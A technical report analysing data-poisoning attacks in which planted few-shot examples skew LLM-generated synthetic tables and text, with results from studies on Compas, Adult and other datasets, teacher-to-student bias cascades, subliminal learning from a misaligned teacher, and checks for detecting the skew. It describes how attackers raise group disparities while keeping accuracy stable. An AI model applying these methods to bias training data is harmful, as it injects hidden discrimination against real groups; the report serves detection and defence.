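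### How accuracy can hold while one group's errors change

Suppose an operator tests two classifiers on 1,000 real people, 500 in the target group and 500 in another group. In the target group 250 people reoffend, and in the other group 200 do. Both classifiers make the same predictions for the other group, predicting that 200 of its members will reoffend and getting 340 of the 500 right.

| Target group | Trained on clean data | Trained on manipulated data |
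|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders it labels positive | 170 of 250 | 220 of 250 |
| Non-reoffenders it labels positive | 80 of 250 | 130 of 250 |
| Correct predictions | 340 of 500 | 340 of 500 |
| Label rate | 50% | 70% |

The second classifier correctly flags 50 more reoffenders and wrongly flags 50 more people who would not have reoffended. These changes cancel out, so both classifiers have an accuracy of 68% and a macro F1 of 0.68. But the disparity goes from −0.10 to −0.30, and the target group's false positive rate rises from 32% to 52%.

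The numbers are invented, but the Compas dataset comes close to these conditions. About 52% of the African-American people in it reoffend, so a classifier that labels more of them positive at random will be right about half the time and lose almost no accuracy. If the target group makes up only 5% of the test records, changing a fifth of the predictions for that group from right to wrong lowers overall accuracy by one percentage point.

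Recasens and colleagues found that the gaps in error rates on Compas also grew with π. At π = 0.3, the gap in true positive rates between the groups was 0.13 with Mixtral's data, 0.29 with Granite's, 0.39 with Qwen's and 0.54 with Mistral's. On Adult, the gap was between 0.03 and 0.13.

Attacks on ordinary training data follow a similar pattern. *Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) reports that false training records can greatly increase the disparity between groups while reducing accuracy only slightly.

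However, accuracy sometimes falls. On Thyroid, macro F1 fell from 0.54 to 0.44 with Granite's data and from 0.44 to 0.37 with Mistral's as π rose from 0 to 0.6. Recasens and colleagues describe utility as largely unchanged because most changes in F1 are within 0.1 or 0.2, but an operator with real test records might well investigate a fall of 0.1.

Diabetes poses the opposite problem, because the attack can make the classifier look better, as it did the synthetic data. The forest trained on real data had a macro F1 of 0.73 and a disparity of 0.29, with older people more likely to receive a diabetes prediction. The forest trained on Qwen's clean data scored 0.69 and 0.37. The forest trained on Qwen's data at π = 0.3 scored 0.73 and 0.29, the same as the forest trained on real data. Comparing each group's error rates might expose the problem, since two classifiers can have the same disparity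 and still make different mistakes.

### Where the shift weakens

The next table shows how much the forest's disparity changes from clean prompts to π = 0.6. The last column divides that change by the change in the synthetic data's disparity, to show roughly how much of the shift reached the classifier.

| Dataset | Granite | Mistral | Mixtral | Qwen | Share of the data's shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
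| Compas | −0.17 | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.23 | About 70% to 125% |
| Thyroid | −0.20 | −0.16 | −0.10 | −0.16 | About 25% to 40% |
| Diabetes | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.18 | About a third |
| Adult | −0.18 | −0.12 | +0.02 | −0.02 | None to about 45% |

On Adult, the forests trained on data from Mixtral and Qwen shifted slightly in the attacker's direction at π = 0.3, by 0.04 and 0.06, and then returned almost to where they started, even though Qwen's synthetic data had shifted by 0.25. The results on Bank Marketing are similarly weak. The forest's disparity rose only modestly with Granite's data and stayed near its baseline with Mixtral's.

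Recasens and colleagues suggest that how much of the shift a classifier inherits depends on the task. On Compas and Thyroid, they argue, no small set of features determines the label, so a classifier readily learns a new link between group and outcome. By the same reasoning, a classifier for Adult can rely on education and working hours and has less need to use the group. This fits the contrast between Compas and Adult, but the share of the shift that reached the classifier on Thyroid was much closer to the share on Diabetes than to the share on Compas.

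The size of the shift in the data probably matters too. On Adult, Granite's data shifted the most, followed by Mistral's, Qwen's and Mixtral's, and the changes in the forests' disparities followed the same order. This is only suggestive, since there were four generators.

One reference value for Adult also looks wrong. The study reports a disparity of +0.13 for the forest trained on real data, the same figure as in its first version, even though the target group has since changed from Black people to married American women. The figure was probably carried over, so it is safer to compare the Adult results with those from the clean synthetic data.

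### Removing race from the inputs

Many developers leave race out of a classifier to prevent discrimination. *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (2017) cites a recidivism model for sentencing whose developers deliberately omitted race, and notes that some predictive-policing products advertise this omission as proof of fairness.

Recasens and colleagues trained random forests on the manipulated Compas data with and without race as an input, to see whether leaving it out would stop the attack. With race included, the disparity on real people rose markedly with π. Without it, the disparity was smaller but still rose slightly.

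They also measured how much the forests relied on race, using mean decrease in impurity. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits the training records by one feature at a time. The measure adds up how much the splits on a feature separate positive from negative records. Both the importance of race and the disparity rose with π. Because the measure is based on the synthetic training records, it shows what the forest learned from them, not how well race actually predicts reoffending.

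The most direct way for a forest to inherit the shift is to use race as an input and learn that African-American people in the data usually reoffend. Without race, it has to use features such as prior convictions and the seriousness of the charge. But the attacker chose those values too, so the forest may learn that people with the planted profile reoffend and apply that rule to people of every race. If African-American people in the real test set fit the profile more often than other people, the share of them labeled as reoffending will rise more.

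Proxies are features that stand in for a protected attribute. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives geographic location as an example and concludes that omitting the attribute is generally not enough to make a classifier fair. In the first version of their study, Recasens and colleagues state that changing labels alone is ineffective if the classifier ignores the protected attribute, so their attacker also chooses the other features. They have not identified which features account for the remaining effect. An operator could find out by planting records with the attacker's labels but ordinary feature values for the group, then checking whether the rise disappears when race is left out.

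Operators who remove an attribute need to remove every column that reveals it. The Compas data stores race in several yes-or-no columns, so deleting only the one for "African-American" would leave much of the information in place. In Adult, deleting the gender column leaves the relationship column, where the value "Wife" reveals the person's gender.

### Four types of classifier

The result might depend on the random forest, so Recasens and colleagues also trained three other classifiers on Granite's Compas data.

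| Classifier | Disparity, clean | π = 0.6 | Macro F1, clean | π = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | −0.52 | −0.41 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Logistic regression | −0.43 | −0.53 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Gradient boosting | −0.34 | −0.38 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| TabPFN | −0.15 | −0.25 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

TabPFN was the most accurate classifier and had the smallest disparity, but the attack shifted its disparity by 0.10, as much as it did for logistic regression. The shift for gradient boosting was only 0.04. The choice of classifier affected disparity more than the attack did, since disparities on clean data ranged from −0.15 to −0.52.

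Beyond the results in this table, Recasens and colleagues trained logistic regression and TabPFN on Compas data from all four generators, and the disparity rose with π while macro F1 stayed largely stable. The disparity also rose with the plainer prompt, which did not ask the generator to mirror its examples. An operator therefore can't count on changing the classifier to remove the attack's effect. The type of classifier can still matter to an attacker, and Chan and Tong found that earlier attacks on training data did not work well across a wide variety of classifiers.

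The random forest results are harder to accept. In this table, the classifier's disparity shrinks from −0.52 to −0.41 under attack. In the main results, for the same generator, dataset and type of classifier, it grows from −0.12 to −0.29. The two clean baselines differ by 0.40, more than twice the effect of the attack in the main results. The reported error margins of 0.01 to 0.02 are too small to explain that difference.

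A single typo is an unlikely explanation, since logistic regression and gradient boosting also have large disparities on the clean data in the second table. The researchers may have trained the four classifiers on a different clean dataset from the one in the main results. If so, two clean datasets from the same generator can produce very different classifiers, and comparing one clean dataset with one manipulated dataset does not reliably measure an attack's effect.

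The text describing these results also contains errors. It describes all four classifiers as more accurate and more unequal under attack, but gradient boosting became slightly less accurate and the random forest became less unequal. It gives the clean baseline for Qwen on Compas as −0.40, but the main table lists −0.34. It also reports changes in disparity above 0.3 for Mistral and Qwen on Compas and Adult, but the largest change in the main table is 0.30, and Qwen's change on Adult at π = 0.6 is 0.02.

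The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. The main table allows 32 comparisons between a manipulated dataset and its clean counterpart, and in 31 of them the forest's disparity moved the way the attacker wanted. These comparisons share 16 clean baselines, so one unusual clean dataset would affect two of them. At π = 0.3, the disparity of the synthetic data moved by more than 0.1 in all 16 combinations of generator and dataset, but the forest's disparity moved that much in only six of them, and in ten at π = 0.6.

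The evidence is strongest on Compas, where the forest inherited the shift with all four generators, and logistic regression and TabPFN inherited it too. The size of the effect on Compas is still uncertain for Granite because the baselines conflict. On Adult and Bank Marketing, whether the classifier inherits the shift depends on the generator. To check a different table, the operator would have to run the test with the generator and classifier they plan to use, and with enough clean datasets to see how much the disparity varies without an attack.

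## How far the results carry over to generated text

Many synthetic datasets consist of text, such as product reviews for training a sentiment classifier, question-answer pairs for testing a search tool, or instructions with answers for training another language model. The people who build these datasets also put demonstrations in the prompt, which they often call seeds. Altered seeds could plausibly skew generated text the way altered records skew tables, but nobody seems to have measured this directly.

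### What an attacker could shift

| Generated text | Counterpart of a label rate | Counterpart of a subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | Share of positive reviews | Reviews of one brand |
| Question-answer pairs | Share of yes-or-no questions with the answer "yes" | Questions about one group of people |
| Instructions with answers | Share of answers that recommend a certain product | Instructions on one topic |

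Seed examples can change the share of each label in the generated text only if the prompt lets the model choose the labels. A prompt in *Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Review Generation with Diverse Writing Styles Using LLMs* (2025) asks for reviews with a similar distribution of ratings to the examples. If an attacker fills the examples with one-star reviews, a model that follows the prompt will reproduce the excess.

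In *Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching* (2025), the operator instead chooses the sentiment of each film review, and the model has to match it while imitating the examples. An attacker can't change the share of positive reviews, but could still change what the reviews are about. If all the negative examples complain about subtitles, a classifier may learn to treat any mention of subtitles as a sign of a negative review.

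*Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2024) recommends choosing the label in advance because it gives the user control over the label distribution. However, the generated text may reveal the label. When the model wrote questions whose answer had to be "false", it used words such as "only" that hinted at the answer. Choosing the label also doesn't determine the subject. The operator controls the overall share of negative reviews but not which brand receives them, so a subgroup shift is still possible.

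Some prompts reverse the effect of the seeds. A question-writing prompt in *FANNO* (2024) contains a paragraph, five seed questions, and an instruction to write something completely different from the seeds. Planting many questions of one type in such a prompt should make that type rarer in the output.

### Evidence that seeds steer text

People follow examples closely when they write questions. *LINGO* (2023) describes DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset whose instructions to human writers included sample questions. Of those samples, 70% began with phrases such as "How many yards", as did about 62% of the questions the writers produced.

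For language models, the best-known method is *Self-Instruct* (2022), which generates a large set of instructions from 175 hand-written seed tasks. The prompt lists eight existing tasks and leaves the ninth blank for the model to fill in. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), Yu, Mou and colleagues used the same seed pool to test how seeds affect newer models. They generated 1,000 instructions in each condition and compared them with the seeds in meaning.

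Models including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4 differed markedly in the kinds of instructions they wrote without seeds. Adding seeds moved their output closer to the seed pool under all four seeding methods tested. This fits the account in which a model's output combines its prior with its demonstrations.

When a method used the whole dataset as seed material, its output was more varied than the seeds, so it was not simply a copy of them. Yu and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of text a set contains. This method scored 29.1, compared with 20.0 for the seed pool and 12.0 for the best model without seeds.

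These seeds were all genuine, and Yu and colleagues did not vary the share of any one kind of task. Their results therefore show that seeds influence the subject matter, but we can't calculate a propagation slope from them.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have altered a known share of the seeds and then measured the resulting rates in generated reviews, question-answer pairs or instructions. The GPT2-XL experiment with film reviews comes close, but it used a very small model and did not look at subgroups. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that an attacker's changes to a small share of reference examples distorted a classifier trained on model-written variants of those examples.

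An operator could measure a propagation slope for text the same way as for tables. Star ratings are easy to count, but the tone of reviews about one group is harder to measure because a person or a second model has to judge each text, and any bias in those judgments affects the result.

### Training on biased text

More evidence exists about the last step, in which a model learns from biased generated text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this effect bias inheritance in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*. They had Llama-3.1-8B write biographies and answer survey questions, then trained the same model on a mixture of real data and its own text, with the generated share set at 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%. This share is not an injection rate, because the study altered no demonstrations. The bias came from instructions, such as a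 request to answer as someone influenced by Spanish culture, or to describe a man and a woman with the same job and write about "the outstanding one".

The training sets were small, with 3,600 examples for gender and 2,833 for culture. The ten tasks gave mixed results.

| Task | Result after training on biased text |
|---|---|
| Identifying a profession from a biography | More accurate for men and less accurate for women |
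| Recommending salaries | Higher for both, with a larger rise for men in most settings |
| Choosing whom to hire | More candidates with Spanish names, fewer with Arabic names |
| Detecting offensive language, hate speech, spam and vulgar language (four tasks) | Generally better when 10% or 20% of the data was generated |
| Detecting bias and abuse (two tasks) | Worse even at low ratios, and worse still at higher ones |
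| Writing stories | Fewer negative adjectives for Spanish characters, more for Arabic characters at ratios such as 20% and 50% |

The differences between men and women are unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 for professions and p = 0.005 for salaries). Li and colleagues show the size of most effects only in charts.

The experiments also included a neutral prompt, which asked for a biography of a nurse, for example, without mentioning gender. Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for five of the six professions. This text was still among the most harmful to accuracy on women's biographies, although an operator who counted the women in it would have expected the opposite.

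The neutral prompt result also makes the other results harder to interpret. Because text that nobody deliberately biased does so much harm, part of the effect may come from training on any generated text. A test of altered seeds would therefore need text from clean seeds as its baseline, just as the tests on tables need clean synthetic data.

The direction of the effect depends on the model too. Four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters also came to favour men in salaries and hiring, and the salary gap generally widened with model size. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model shifted towards women instead, as did GPT-4o-mini when Li and colleagues replaced half of 89,600 real biographies with biased ones. They suggest that GPT-4o-mini's earlier fairness training may explain its shift. An operator therefore can't predict from the generated text which group will be disadvantaged.

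### Repeated rounds

Some developers train a model on generated text, use it to generate more, and train again. When Li and colleagues did this with Llama, using half real and half generated data in each round, the salaries the model recommended rose for men and fell for women. Its accuracy at identifying professions declined for both.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, ran a similar test with few-shot prompts, each containing three real biographies redrawn every time. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on its own output for five rounds. For each of 28 professions, they measured the gap between men and women in how often the model correctly identified the person's profession, then combined the gaps into one score.

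| | Real data only | Round 2 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Accuracy at identifying professions | 80.1% | 78.9% | 71.7% |
| Perplexity (lower means the model predicts text better) | 16.1 | 12.6 | 11.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 42.1% | 38.8% | 24.6% |

By round two, the gender gap had grown by more than 40% while accuracy had barely changed. The gap later shrank, but by then the model was worse at the task, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, was no better than guessing. Perplexity improved throughout, but that may not mean the model got better, because Proskurina and colleagues calculated it on each round's own training text, and generated text tends to be easier to predict.

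Nobody had altered the examples in this experiment, so if an operator found a wider gender gap after two rounds, it would not be evidence of an attack.

### Poisoned generators and altered demonstrations

An attacker can also bias generated text by poisoning the generator's training data. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, tested how much of this poison reaches the synthetic data. They trained Llama 3 8B on data in which 2% of the samples were false, such as ones giving the wrong value for the mathematical constant *e*. They then asked the model ordinary questions from public datasets and searched its answers for the planted content.

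Liang and colleagues report that planted content appeared in under 0.1% of synthetic outputs, although the individual results in their tables range from 0% to 1.1%. In one test, the model gave the planted falsehood every time the researchers asked about it directly, but only 0.22% of the synthetic answers contained it.

The poisoned model rarely had reason to repeat the false content because the attacker did not control the questions, and at most 0.24% of the questions in the datasets concerned a poisoned topic. Adding more poison to the training data would not make such questions more common. Liang and colleagues then found a way to make the false content appear substantially more often in the generated data, so operators can't rely on synthetic data staying clean when the generator is poisoned.

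Someone who supplies demonstrations influences the query, because the demonstrations are part of it. Suppose an attacker writes 10 of 175 seed tasks and each prompt contains eight tasks drawn at random. About 38% of the prompts will contain at least one of the attacker's tasks. The share of skewed output could be smaller, since most of those prompts also contain seven tasks the attacker didn't write. But the attacker no longer has to wait for a question on the right topic, so the low rates for ordinary poisoning give little reason to think altered demonstrations would have a small effect.

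### From teacher to student

Results from *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* also suggest that access to the queries matters. In that study, a large "teacher" model writes answers that a smaller "student" model learns from. The attacker wants both models to advertise an invented company in summaries of product reviews, and can sample queries from the task the student will learn.

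The advertisement appeared in 69.4% of the teacher's summaries and 76.9% of the student's when 25 of the teacher's 10,000 samples were false. It never appeared in other tasks. In a second version, the attacker spread 50 false samples over many tasks. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the teacher advertised the company in 5.6% of its answers and the student in 33.4%. *Cascading Adversarial Bias* reports that both models did about as well as clean ones on general-knowledge tests.

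A reader could find the company's name in those answers, but in subliminal learning the generated text shows little or no trace of the bias. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives the example of a teacher model that is prompted with "You love owls" and then continues sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers often comes to prefer owls too. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* that social biases can spread similarly, through harmless-looking stories and code from a misaligned teacher.

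In the owl example, the teacher's bias comes from its prompt, as it would with altered demonstrations. If altered demonstrations had the same effect, counting labels or brand names in the generated text would not reveal the bias. However, nobody appears to have tested this, and prompted biases do not transfer reliably. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), a prompted bias transferred to a meaningful degree in only one of four models.

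### What survives rewriting

Developers also use language models to rewrite existing web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted several kinds of text in web documents, had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, and then checked what remained of the planted text.

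| Planted text | Documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| A claim that one company or product is better than a rival | 65.3% |
| An artificial trigger phrase | 6.7% |
| Random characters | 1.2% |
| A word-for-word repetition of a question | 1.0% |

Rewriting removed almost all the unnatural-looking text but kept about two-thirds of the fluent claims. Plausible false records in tables are also more likely to remain than implausible ones.

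The 65.3% was measured on source documents, whose claims a model is supposed to keep when it paraphrases them. It does not predict how often a claim in a seed would reappear, because a model uses seeds as examples for writing something new. Some pipelines, such as *FANNO*, use both kinds of input. In its question-writing prompt, the paragraph supplies the facts and the seeds affect only the form of the question. A false claim would be more likely to enter that dataset through the paragraph, and an operator who checked only the seeds would miss it.

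## Detecting manipulated examples and skewed output

An operator can look for manipulation by checking the few-shot examples, checking the finished dataset, or regenerating the data without one contributor's records. Checking the examples takes the least effort, but most checks require a trusted sample, and someone who generates data from 80 records may not have one.

| Check | When | What it needs | What it misses |
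|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the prompt's SPD with that of clean prompts | Before generation | A pool of trusted records | Attacks no larger than the chance variation between prompts |
| Filter out unusual records | Before generation | Trusted records to train the filter | Planted records with ordinary values |
| Score the whole dataset's fidelity | After generation | Trusted records | Changes in one group or one pair of columns |
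| Compare each group's label rate | After generation | Trusted records from that group, or a published rate | Groups that nobody thought to check |
| Leave out one contributor | In a second round of generation | A log of who supplied each record | Several attackers working together |

### Testing the prompt's disparity

A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in the prompt. The operator calculates the prompt's SPD, then shuffles the labels among the 80 records 1,000 times, recalculating the SPD after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an SPD at least as far from zero as the original. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as a warning.

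This version needs only the prompt, but it flags any link between group and label, including a real one. In the earlier Adult example, the clean prompt had 40 women, 10 with high incomes, and 40 men, 20 with high incomes. Shuffling gives a p-value of about 0.04, so the clean prompt fails. Once the attacker has planted 24 high-income women, 31 of 52 women and 14 of 28 men have high incomes. The p-value rises to about 0.5, so the manipulated prompt passes.

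Recasens and colleagues made a better comparison with the 1,000 clean prompts of real records described earlier. Their p-value shows how unusual the attacked prompt's SPD was compared with those of the clean prompts. They also call it a permutation p-value, although it comes from new draws of records. As before, planted positive labels lower the printed SPD.

| Dataset | Range of 95% of clean prompts | SPD at π = 0.3 | p | SPD at π = 0.6 | p |
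|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.043 to 0.369 | −0.325 | 0.002 | −0.609 | 0.002 |
| Compas | −0.350 to 0.112 | −0.395 | 0.024 | −0.358 | 0.042 |
| Diabetes | 0.076 to 0.513 | −0.256 | 0.002 | −0.318 | 0.002 |
| Thyroid | −0.275 to 0.178 | −0.288 | 0.038 | −0.517 | 0.002 |

The ranges shown are for the comparison at π = 0.3. The ranges for π = 0.6 differ slightly because the researchers drew new clean prompts for that comparison.

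The test clearly separates attacked from clean prompts on Adult and Diabetes, but the margin on Compas is thin. At π = 0.3, the attacked prompt is 0.045 outside the clean range, and relabelling three of its roughly 50 African-American records would have brought it inside that range. At π = 0.6, it is 0.006 outside. Each of these figures also comes from a single prompt. The rough calculation in the section on plausible false records puts the average SPD of a Compas prompt with 24 planted records at about −0.35, the edge of the clean range, so about half of such prompts would pass the test.

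If the pipeline draws different genuine records for each prompt, the operator can average the SPD over several prompts. For Compas, averaging over ten would narrow the clean range from about ±0.23 around its centre to about ±0.07. Averaging doesn't help when every prompt contains the same 80 records.

The p-value of 0.002 appears so often because it is the smallest that 1,000 draws can give. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that many software packages report a p-value of exactly zero when no random draw is as extreme as the data. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) derives the usual correction, (b + 1)/(w + 1), where w is the number of draws and b is the number at least as extreme as the data. With b = 0 and w = 1,000, this gives 0.001, and doubling it to allow for shifts in either direction gives 0.002. An operator who needs a smaller p-value has to draw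 more prompts.

### Filtering out unusual records

An Isolation Forest, a common outlier detector, splits the data at random points until each record is alone and treats the records that take the fewest splits as the most unusual. Recasens and colleagues trained one on real data and applied it to prompts with 48 planted records and 32 genuine ones (π = 0.6).

| Dataset | Planted records removed | Genuine records removed | Prompt SPD before | Prompt SPD after |
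|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45 of 48 | 14 of 32 | −0.839 | −0.944 |
| Compas | 48 of 48 | 15 of 32 | −0.358 | −0.133 |
| Diabetes | 37 of 48 | 17 of 32 | −0.318 | −0.188 |
| Thyroid | 42 of 48 | 16 of 32 | −0.517 | −0.433 |

On Adult, the filter removed 94% of the planted records and still made the disparity worse. The reported figures fit a simple explanation. An SPD of −0.944 is what results if the three remaining planted women are the only members of the target group left, all with high incomes, and only one of the other 18 people has a high income (1/18 − 1 = −0.944). The starting value of −0.839 fits five high earners among 31 other people. The filter would then have removed four of those five, probably because high earners are less common in the real data and so look unusual. (Elsewhere the study gives −0.609 for the unfiltered Adult prompt at this injection rate, perhaps from another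 draw.)

On Compas, the filter removed every planted record and returned the statistical parity difference (SPD) to its real value of about −0.13. But only 17 records remained, and with so few examples the generator relies more on what it learned in training.

In all four datasets, the filter discarded between 44% and 53% of the genuine records. A stricter definition of "unusual" would keep more of them but would probably also keep more of the planted ones. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested more cautious filters on text. The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary maths problems and set three anomaly detectors to flag 2% of the total. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, which resembled ordinary training examples.

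Training the filter requires real records, and Recasens and colleagues point out that people who generate data from a few examples often have none to spare. Training it on the records in the prompt would be risky because at π = 0.6 most of them are planted and similar to one another, so the genuine ones would look unusual. The published figures cover only this injection rate, so they don't measure how well the filter would work against 24 planted records.

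### Why whole-dataset scores can miss the attack

Operators often compare synthetic data with real data using fidelity scores. Recasens and colleagues calculated two such scores for the protected attribute and the label, and separately for all the other features. For Qwen-70B on Adult, the scores differed between these two groups.

| Distance from the real data | No injection | π = 0.3 | π = 0.6 |
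|---|---|---|---|
| Association distance, other features | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.116 |
| Association distance, group and label | 0.081 | 0.119 | 0.233 |
| MMD, other features | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.037 |
| MMD, group and label | 0.028 | 0.042 | 0.120 |

The link between group and label moved much further from the real data, while the links among the other features hardly changed. An average over the whole table barely shows this, because Adult has 105 pairs of columns and a rise of 0.152 in one pair raises the average by about 0.001.

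*Limits of Per-Group Privacy Gates for Synthetic Tables* (Tapre, 2026) reports the same dilution in privacy tests. When a synthetic table exposed every real record of a class that made up 3% of the training data, the table's overall score still passed at a 5% tolerance.

Scores for single columns do sometimes change under attack. Granite-8B's divergence from the real numerical columns of Adult doubled, from 0.096 to 0.201, as π rose to 0.6. But Qwen's stayed at 0.174 when π rose to 0.3. Granite's attacked data scored 0.122 at that rate, better than Qwen's clean data, so no fixed threshold would separate clean data from attacked data across generators.

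Two further studies deliberately broke the link between features and labels to test which checks would detect it. *CoRTeC* (2026) reports that a table with a permuted label column differed from a real sample on every measure of conditional rates and usefulness, but not on the single-column measures. One of its measures, conditional total variation, averages the gap between real and synthetic label rates over a set of groups. A 40-point gap in one group out of 20 raises this average by only two points, so the operator should also check the largest gap.

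Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, built three synthetic versions each of Adult and Covertype, a forestry dataset. The versions had the same features, but their labels were either faithful, shuffled, or flipped in one region of the data. Single-column scores could not distinguish the versions, and MMD changed no more than it would from noise. Oda then trained two classifiers to tell real rows from synthetic ones, one using only the features and the other also using the label. The label should help only if its relation to the features differs between the real and synthetic data. Adding it gave an improvement of at most 0.0002 for the faithful labels, 0.008 to 0.038 for the flipped ones, and 0.041 to 0.074 for the shuffled ones, out of a maximum of about 0.69.

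The same applies to language models that imitate people. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) had four models answer survey questions on behalf of real respondents. Matching the overall distribution of answers did not guarantee the right differences between groups, so the researchers recommend checking each property that the intended use depends on.

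### Checking the group-label pair

On Compas, the association distance for group and label rose with all four generators at π = 0.3. With Mistral-7B, it rose from 0.102 to 0.300. But Qwen's clean data already scored 0.381, higher than Mistral's data at π = 0.6 (0.360), so the operator needs a clean baseline from the same generator.

The check also failed in some cases. With Mistral on Adult, the distance fell from 0.038 to 0.004 at π = 0.3, which looks like an almost perfect match. The strength of association between two categorical columns doesn't show its direction, so an attack that reverses a gap can look like an improvement. A disparity can mislead in the same way as it passes through zero. Calculating each group's label rate is easier and avoids this problem.

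Recasens and colleagues argue that the attack remains hard to detect even though it worsens the fidelity scores, because an operator with 80 examples has no large real dataset to compare the synthetic data against. This argument is reasonable for scores that need the full distribution of every column, but weaker for one group's label rate. An operator can compare that rate with a published figure, such as the national diabetes rate among people in their twenties, if the local population is similar.

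The argument also conflicts with the study's other evidence of stealth, that classifiers trained on the data stay accurate on real, labelled test records. An operator who has such records, with the protected attribute included, can use them to check each group's label rate. Without labelled records, an operator can't check accuracy either. The study's conclusion is more moderate and accepts that structural and anomaly-based checks can detect manipulation in some settings. The attack is well hidden from an operator who looks only at accuracy or overall fidelity, but much less so from one who has enough trusted records and checks the right group.

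### How many trusted records are enough?

Suppose that a group's label rate should be 25% and an attack has raised it to 35% in the generated data. As in the earlier example of a small group, the size of the trusted sample limits the test. A standard formula gives the number of trusted records needed from that group:

n = (1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is 0.25 and p₁ is 0.35. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the shift (the test's power). The test needs about 156 records. If the operator instead assumes the generated rate of 35% and tests whether the trusted records contradict it, the test needs about 169.

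| Rise in the group's label rate | Records needed, one group checked | Records needed, 50 groups checked |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 30% | 610 | 1,310 |
| 25% to 35% | 156 | 334 |
| 25% to 45% | 40 | 85 |
| 25% to 65% | 10 | 21 |

The last column uses a lower false-alarm rate of 0.1% per group to keep the rate for all 50 groups together at or below 5%. The formula is only approximate for the smallest numbers.

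These records all come from the group itself. If the group makes up 10% of the population, a random sample needs about 1,560 records to contain 156 of its members, and an operator with 1,560 records has much less reason to generate data from 80 records. Collecting extra records only from the group at risk is more realistic. The operator needs only each record's group and label, which may be easier to obtain than full records.

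For very small groups, no disparity is large enough to detect. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated how large a group must be for tests of statistical parity difference (SPD) to detect a disadvantage. When half the population gets a negative outcome, a group of ten needs at least nine negative outcomes before the test finds a significant disadvantage. When 90% of the population does, a group needs at least 35 members, all with negative outcomes. For small groups, they recommend a Bayesian estimate that shows the remaining uncertainty. Such a group may pass the test only because it has too few members for a disparity to be detected, so the operator should report it as untested.

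### Many groups, many false alarms

Five racial categories, two sexes and five age bands make 50 combinations. If the operator tests each at the 5% level and the tests are independent, a clean dataset will produce 2.5 false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is 92%. Tests on overlapping groups, such as women and Black women, share records and so aren't independent, which means the exact chance will differ.

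The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Holm's version is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by 50, the next with 5% divided by 49, and so on, stopping at the first one that isn't small enough. Either method requires a p-value below 0.001 to raise the first alarm, so 1,000 random draws are too few, because the smallest two-sided p-value they can produce is 0.002.

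In Tapre's experiments with privacy checks, only 13 of 50 clean releases passed when any sign of a leak in 54 checks was enough to block a release. With Holm's correction, 47 passed. Tapre, who is developing a commercial product with such checks, also found that three successive designs rejected clean data for various reasons. An operator should therefore run the whole set of checks on data from clean prompts before relying on an alarm.

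The operator can also test fewer groups, provided they choose them before looking at the results. In *AuditLock*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) propose committing to the datasets, subgroups, analyses and tolerances before anyone opens the trusted sample. They also require that a deliberately bad dataset fail the test. If someone keeps adjusting the data until it passes, they have partly fitted it to the trusted sample, which then no longer gives an independent test.

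Opoku and Banahene want to certify that a dataset is good enough, which takes far more records than detecting a problem. They compare the errors of models trained on real and synthetic data. For differences that can range from −1 to 1, with a margin of 0.1, their rule requires about 2,950 records for one check and 6,100 for 50 checks. The rule is cautious, so a dataset that fails certification may still be sound. But an operator with 156 records from a group can't conclude that the group's label rate is right just because the test detected no problem.

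### Leaving out one contributor

If several people supplied the demonstrations, the operator can, even without a trusted sample, leave out each person's records in turn, regenerate the data, and see whose absence changes the output most.

For example, four hospitals each supply 20 records. Each of the three honest hospitals supplies ten records of young patients, two of whom have diabetes. The attacker at the fourth supplies 20 records of young patients, all with diabetes. The last column assumes a propagation slope of 0.75.

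| Records in the prompt | Young patients with diabetes | Expected change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| All four hospitals | 26 of 50 (52%) | |
| Without one honest hospital | 24 of 40 (60%) | +6 points |
| Without the attacker's hospital | 6 of 30 (20%) | −24 points |

Removing any hospital also shortens the prompt from 80 records to 60, which can itself change the output. So the operator should compare the outputs of the four shortened prompts with one another, and repeat at least one run to see how much the results vary by chance. About 65 generated young patients per run are enough to detect a 24-point drop, so the test doesn't require 5,000 rows each time.

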